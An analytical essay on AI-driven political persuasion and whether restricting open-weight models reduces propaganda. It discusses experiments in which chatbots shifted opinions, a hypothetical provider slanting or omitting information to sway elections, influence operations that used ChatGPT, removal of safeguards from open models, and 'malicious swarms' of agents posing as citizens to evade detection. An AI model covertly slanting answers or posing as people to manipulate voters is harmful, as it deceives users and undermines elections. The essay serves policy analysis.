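The first two rows match the shares of people who use any chatbot for news in Britain and worldwide. The third is more realistic for a large provider, because the chatbot in the experiment could mention basic income to anyone who talked about work or money, even if they didn't want news. About 35 percent of the EU's population, or 159.1 million people, use ChatGPT's search function. At that reach, the campaign would change the result only if the vote were very close. It would also sway fewer voters than Nazi radio is thought to have swayed in five weeks in 1933. With an effect of 3.7 points, the top of the margin of error, the gap between the two sides would change by 2.6 points, which would decide many more elections.

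A provider could also push several policies at once. Ten campaigns would move hardly more votes than one if they changed the minds of the same few impressionable people each time. They could move close to ten times as many if each campaign won over different people, all of whom voted based on that issue. But slanting answers on many subjects would give outside auditors more chances to detect the slant.

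Eight weeks is also a short time, and nobody has followed people who have used the same slanted chatbot since they were at school. The weekly surveys gave no sign that the effect was growing, which counts against the idea that small nudges add up. In Britain, even a strong effect mostly faded within a year, but a chatbot can repeat its argument, so the effect of any one remark doesn't need to last.

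None of these experiments tested omission, which may be the bigger danger. A suspicious user could notice the words the chatbot added to argue for basic income, but has no added words to notice when a chatbot leaves out a scandal. The damage then depends mainly on whether the user hears about the scandal elsewhere.

People with no other source are therefore the most exposed, but the experiment provides little evidence about them. Its participants were more politically engaged than the average voter. About 83 percent had voted in 2024, compared with 72 percent of all registered voters in those states. Even if people with other sources shifted by only one point on average, people without them could have shifted much more, and the experiment may have included too few of them to show it.

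### The same power in other hands

People other than AI providers can also use these methods. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues took a version of Llama small enough to run on a laptop, had it write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and used a second model to pick the one most likely to persuade. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In tests that Velez and colleagues ran before their main experiment, DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights are public, moved opinions on basic income by 0.56 standard deviations in one open conversation, compared with 0.82 for Claude.

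Building the small persuader still took resources that few propagandists have. The researchers trained the second model, a version of GPT-4o, through OpenAI's paid service on more than 56,000 conversations with real people. The British government's AI Security Institute, which helped run the experiments, withholds most of the transcripts from the 2026 study, partly because somebody could use them to train another persuasive model.

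A propagandist's main difficulty is finding people to talk to. To match a provider that moved 10 million users by one point, the owner of an open-weight model would have to win over 100,000 people. At 21 points per conversation, that means getting about 476,000 strangers to spend several minutes discussing politics with a bot. The text would cost very little, but as Rand points out, chatbots can persuade only people who engage with them. A bot that pretends to be human also has to write at a human pace, which removes its advantage over a good debater, though it could still work all night at almost no cost.

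Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports from 2026 of political campaigns and covert influence operations using AI to hold text conversations with voters. They add that cheap, widely available persuasion could also help small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents, though they leave open whether it will. If it did, that would be a point in favour of open access.

If persuasive models were restricted to a few providers, a provider could let its model produce arguments for one side of a referendum and block arguments for the other, even if every party could buy the same service. Parties with open-weight models wouldn't need the provider's permission. Their bots would also have to compete for voters' attention, whereas if a provider slanted its own chatbot, only the user would be there to challenge it in the conversation.

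## Whether withholding models reduces deception, and how long it can be kept up

Withholding strong models reduces deception only if deceivers need those models and can't get anything as good elsewhere. The influence operations investigators have described so far depended more on fake identities and large followings than on the quality of the writing. Open models catch up with the best closed ones within months, at least at hacking, so the value of withholding a model depends on what people do in the meantime.

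### What an open model adds to propaganda

The marginal risk of an open-weight model depends on what a propagandist would use without it. Someone who wants a thousand fake letters to newspapers could hire writers, pay for a hosted model or run an open model from last year. GLM-5.3 is much cheaper than the writers, but it may do the job no better than last year's model, which nobody can withdraw. Anyone who wants to withhold the next open model therefore has to show what it would add to the help propagandists already get from AI.

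A rough equation shows where a new model could matter:

people deceived = messages × readers per message × share of readers who believe them

AI has mainly made it cheaper to produce more messages, and writing them was already a small expense. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a plan for political interference in Africa, drawn up by someone linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network. Its most ambitious project would have cost up to $600,000 a year. Even a closed model could write a million letters for a few hundred dollars, so the lower price of an open one hardly matters. It matters even less to a party that advertises openly, since anyone who can pay for television airtime can pay for a hosted model.

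Finding readers is harder than generating posts. A Rybar user had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, and six accounts on X each published one. A post from an account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, while one from an account with 827 followers got 57. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI.

Whether readers believe a message depends partly on its argument, and experiments have found that AI models, including open ones, argue well with people who are willing to talk to them. It also depends on who seems to be speaking, so a fake journalist or research institute may help a propagandist more than better prose would.

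### Operations that used hosted models

Providers can count the operations they discover because they keep logs. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) described ten cases, including comment spam apparently from the Philippines and covert influence attempts with possible links to Russia and Iran. In the October edition, OpenAI counted more than 40 networks since February 2024, though that figure includes hackers and scammers. Most of the networks were adding AI to their existing methods.

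The operation that OpenAI has rated highest for impact came to light in October 2026. Russians ran the Social Research Center, a supposed research platform in Latin America, through an invented person called Mia Clark. Their main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* named the operation "Dark Clark". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), it was the first that OpenAI had placed in category 5 of its six-category scale.

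Yet AI wrote little of the propaganda. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. Antoniuk (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the center's published work was original research by local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. ChatGPT did help the operators make fake leaked documents.

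At the same time, OpenAI closed a group of Iranian accounts whose operators had placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists. Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) reports that the two campaigns scored 4 and 5 out of 6. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) had described Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an "expert community" based in Israel.

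A more capable model might have helped these operators write, but an editor could have stopped an article from any model by checking whether its named author existed. The ratings also warrant some caution, because part of the evidence comes from operators' reports to their superiors, which they had reason to exaggerate. OpenAI also benefits when the public sees it catching foreign agents.

OpenAI hosts the model and doesn't allow access from Russia, but the Russians got around this with VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Hosting helped afterwards, because OpenAI could read what the operators had written, close their accounts and give the authorities information about both operations.

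### A Chinese operation that went ahead without ChatGPT

In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. The plan included posting negative comments from fake accounts and emailing Japanese politicians while posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without its help.

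The user also gave ChatGPT reports on a much larger effort to harass and silence critics of the Chinese government. It involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and AI models running on the operators' own computers, including the open-weight DeepSeek and Qwen.

The campaign against Takaichi seems to have failed anyway. None of the YouTube videos OpenAI found had more than four views, and the most popular image on the art site Pixiv had 108. By the user's count, social networks took down almost 200 of the accounts in the first few days. OpenAI probably didn't find everything, but on this evidence the social networks did more to limit the campaign by removing accounts than OpenAI did by refusing to plan it.

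OpenAI learned about the open-weight models only because somebody used ChatGPT to edit the paperwork. When people run a downloaded model, only they have a log of its use, and a finished post doesn't usually show which model wrote it. We therefore can't tell from the known cases whether propagandists prefer hosted or open models. The careful ones may use open models, which would leave the careless ones in OpenAI's reports.

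This is a good argument for concentrated control. If every capable model were hosted, investigators could discover more operations, including those the provider failed to prevent. But investigators would depend on the provider's willingness to look and to publish what it found. A Chinese provider is unlikely to expose the Chinese police, and the logs used to identify propagandists could also be used to identify dissidents.

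Developers can't solve the problem by building safeguards into open models, because users can remove them. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, says removal sometimes takes only minutes, though he still thinks developers should be required to include safeguards. Removing them matters less for propaganda than for hacking, because a request for a letter in the voice of a tired nurse seldom triggers a safeguard anyway.

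### Groups of coordinated agents

The cases so far may be a poor guide to what comes next. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), who include Nick Bostrom and the persuasion researcher David Rand, argue that groups of AI agents could change how propaganda works. They define a malicious swarm as a set of agents that

- keep lasting identities and memories,
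- pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content,
- adapt to people's reactions as they happen,
- need little human supervision, and
- can work across several platforms.

Ordinary bots tend to copy one another, and social networks catch them by looking for accounts that behave too similarly. Members of a swarm could each have their own style and daily routine. They might spend months chatting in a gardening forum before they all started posting doubts about an election result. They could also test thousands of messages and keep the ones that worked. In the equation above, a swarm could increase both the readers per message and the share who believe it, which lowering the price of text does not do by itself.

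Like any group of fake citizens, a swarm could also make agreement misleading. If one program poses as 40 people in the forum, a member may count a single operator's claim as 40 pieces of evidence.

Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as possibilities that depend on how social networks, advertisers and governments behave. They cite reassuring evidence from 2016, when a Russian agency used fake accounts to influence Americans on Twitter. One percent of users saw 70 percent of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the limits of human labour, which AI could remove, but another possible explanation is that strangers on the internet rarely change how people vote.

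Newer cases show some automation. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts that probably came from China. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), operators asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several social networks and manage interactions there. They also had it remove links from text and format data for worksheets, which suggests that people were still doing much of the work. The Chinese police operation was even less like a swarm, since it had hundreds of staff.

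Hacking gives a stronger hint of what agents can do. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's log of the July break-in by OpenAI's agents contained more than 17,000 events. Agents can evidently carry out a long operation without being told each step. Winning a gardening forum's trust over months takes a different skill, and none of these reports describes a swarm of agents that has done it.

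If swarms do work, the difference between hosted and open models will matter more. A provider might notice that one customer was running 5,000 gardener personas, but nobody monitors a private copy of an open model. Social networks could still look for coordination, whichever model the operator used. Schroeder and colleagues want them to do this continuously and under public audit, looking at how accounts behave so that nobody has to rule on what is true. They expect attackers to adapt and warn that governments could misuse such rules against networks they dislike.

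The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies propaganda across hundreds of websites that few people visit, probably so that AI developers will collect it as training text. Keeping models private does not protect against this, because closed models are also trained on text from the web.

### How far behind open models are

The best estimate of how long restrictions on closed models can delay hackers is still the four to seven months given in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), down from an earlier six to ten months.

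AISI measured the gap by finding the closed model that an open model could match and counting the months between their releases. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, which involved 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker because it has fewer tests of this kind.

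AISI warns that the estimate can't be applied to other abilities. It also says the figures don't predict whether open models will repeat the sudden jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

The estimate is especially unhelpful for propaganda. Withholding closed models' weights can prevent a harmful use only from when closed models become good enough for it until open models do. Closed models may have become good enough to attack well-defended networks very recently, but they were good enough for persuasive political writing by 2024, if not earlier. In experiments published in 2025, a model small enough to run on a laptop was at least as persuasive as the GPT-4o of August 2024. Even a seven-month gap starting that August would have closed in March 2025.

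A better closed model may still persuade more people, but the advantage seems modest, since much larger models were only slightly more persuasive in the same experiments. A propagandist who has to use last year's model loses very little, unless the job needs something older models do badly, such as running a swarm for months. Nobody has published an estimate like AISI's for that ability.

### What a ban would require

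In *Policy Approaches*, the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, lists several ways a government could restrict open weights: a ban on wide distribution, export controls, licences for firms that receive the weights, and compulsory staged release. In November 2026, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers asked in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open weights would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for countries that want control over their own technology.

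The answers depend on whom the law can reach:

| Who has the model | What the US government could do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| American developers | Forbid them to publish weights | Weights they have already published |
| American download sites and cloud companies | Order them to remove a model | Foreign services and private computers |
| Chinese developers | Impose sanctions or restrict their access to chips | Weights they publish anyway |
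| People with their own copies | Make possession or use a crime | Copies the police don't find |

MacCarthy thinks a ban on models that fail safety tests would work better than critics expect. He quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that "once weights are published, they are shared globally in minutes". MacCarthy replies that most people get models from Hugging Face or run them on computers belonging to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. He adds that governments ban guns and pirated films even though some people still get them. He argues that a ban would put ordinary companies off using a model, but admits that the main gap would be services and users abroad.

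His argument is strongest for very large models. Kimi K3 needs a data centre, so losing the American cloud companies would be a serious obstacle. Qwen 3.8 27B would take up about 27 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The ban might therefore hinder hackers who want the most capable model, while a propagandist who needed only fluent letters could keep working on a laptop.

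Copies that people already have are the hardest to deal with. Hugging Face recorded more than 400,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a month. To remove private copies, the police would have to search people's computers, much as the king's messengers once searched houses for unlicensed books. According to *The open weight paradox*, an American export rule for the weights of very large models avoided this problem by exempting weights that were already published. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls work only at the right chokepoints.

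Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the best open models also come from outside the United States. A US ban would stop Meta from publishing its models but wouldn't stop Moonshot. Hedlin wants the US government to support safer American open models so that China doesn't supply everyone. Singapore already bases its national model on Qwen, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and security. If American open models disappeared, more countries would probably do the same, and more of the world's chatbots would inherit the choices Chinese developers made in training.

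A ban might also face trouble in American courts. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect model weights, partly because judges in a 1990s encryption case distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine. They think courts would probably allow a requirement for approval before release, but that Congress would have to create it. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech and would build free speech protections into any licensing system regardless. That is sensible for a medium of communication, since officials could use their power to refuse licences against models that merely irritate them.

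### What governments have done so far

American policy on open models has shifted back and forth but has not reached a ban. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models up to 30 days before release. Officials showed companies the details on 4 August. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the voluntary reviews would leave out open models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) added that the government might still review open models later if their abilities improved sharply. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include them after all.

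Officials also threatened Chinese developers. In July, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the government might put them on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to foreign organisations. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government hadn't done so by mid-October, and describes narrower measures such as bans on government purchases.

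The newest restriction requires foreign data centres with customers in countries such as China and Russia to identify, from 16 November, who is using their advanced American chips, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. This could slow the training of future Chinese models, but it doesn't affect weights that people have already downloaded. Just Security similarly argues that export controls in general may gain time but are unlikely to succeed once developers worldwide are adapting open models. In December, the Business Software Alliance was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open weights, according to Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

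China could do more than the United States to reduce the supply of new open models. Uren cites reports that Beijing is considering export limits on them, and doubts that the Chinese government will remain comfortable with companies giving away models that anyone can turn into hacking tools. MacCarthy hopes the two governments will cooperate against cyberattacks and biological weapons. They are less likely to cooperate against propaganda, since China's own police produce it. If both governments stopped companies from publishing open models, independent newspapers would lose their models but the police would not.

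### When a delay of some months is worth having

Delaying a model's release is worth the loss to the public only if the delay has a real chance of preventing harm. That chance is close to zero for a model that merely writes good propaganda, because people already have models that do this. To justify a delay, the model must have a new ability, such as running a convincing swarm of fake accounts, and other developers must not be about to publish a model that can do the same.

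Defenders also have to use the delay, because otherwise withholding a model for four months only postpones the harm by four months. Software companies can repair a flaw during that time, and the repair still protects people after attackers get the model. Defenders against propaganda have fewer such repairs, but they have some. Social networks could train their detectors on fake accounts generated by a new model before anyone else had access to the model. Newspapers could start checking that unfamiliar contributors exist, which would have made the Iranian operation harder.

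Even a short delay can help if it lasts past an election. If a developer finished a model in August that could run swarms well, and open models caught up four to seven months later, as they have in hacking, they would arrive between December and March, too late for a November vote. The effect of a persuasive conversation fades, so a campaign that missed the last weeks before the vote would lose much of its value. The delay would do little to stop slow efforts to turn a community against its neighbours, because those have no fixed date.

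The restriction must also apply to the people who already have the model. During the delay, only the provider and its approved customers can use the new ability, and their rivals can't easily study it or use the same ability in response. If the approved customers include the governing party's advertising agency, delaying publication until after the election could cause more deception than publishing the model immediately.
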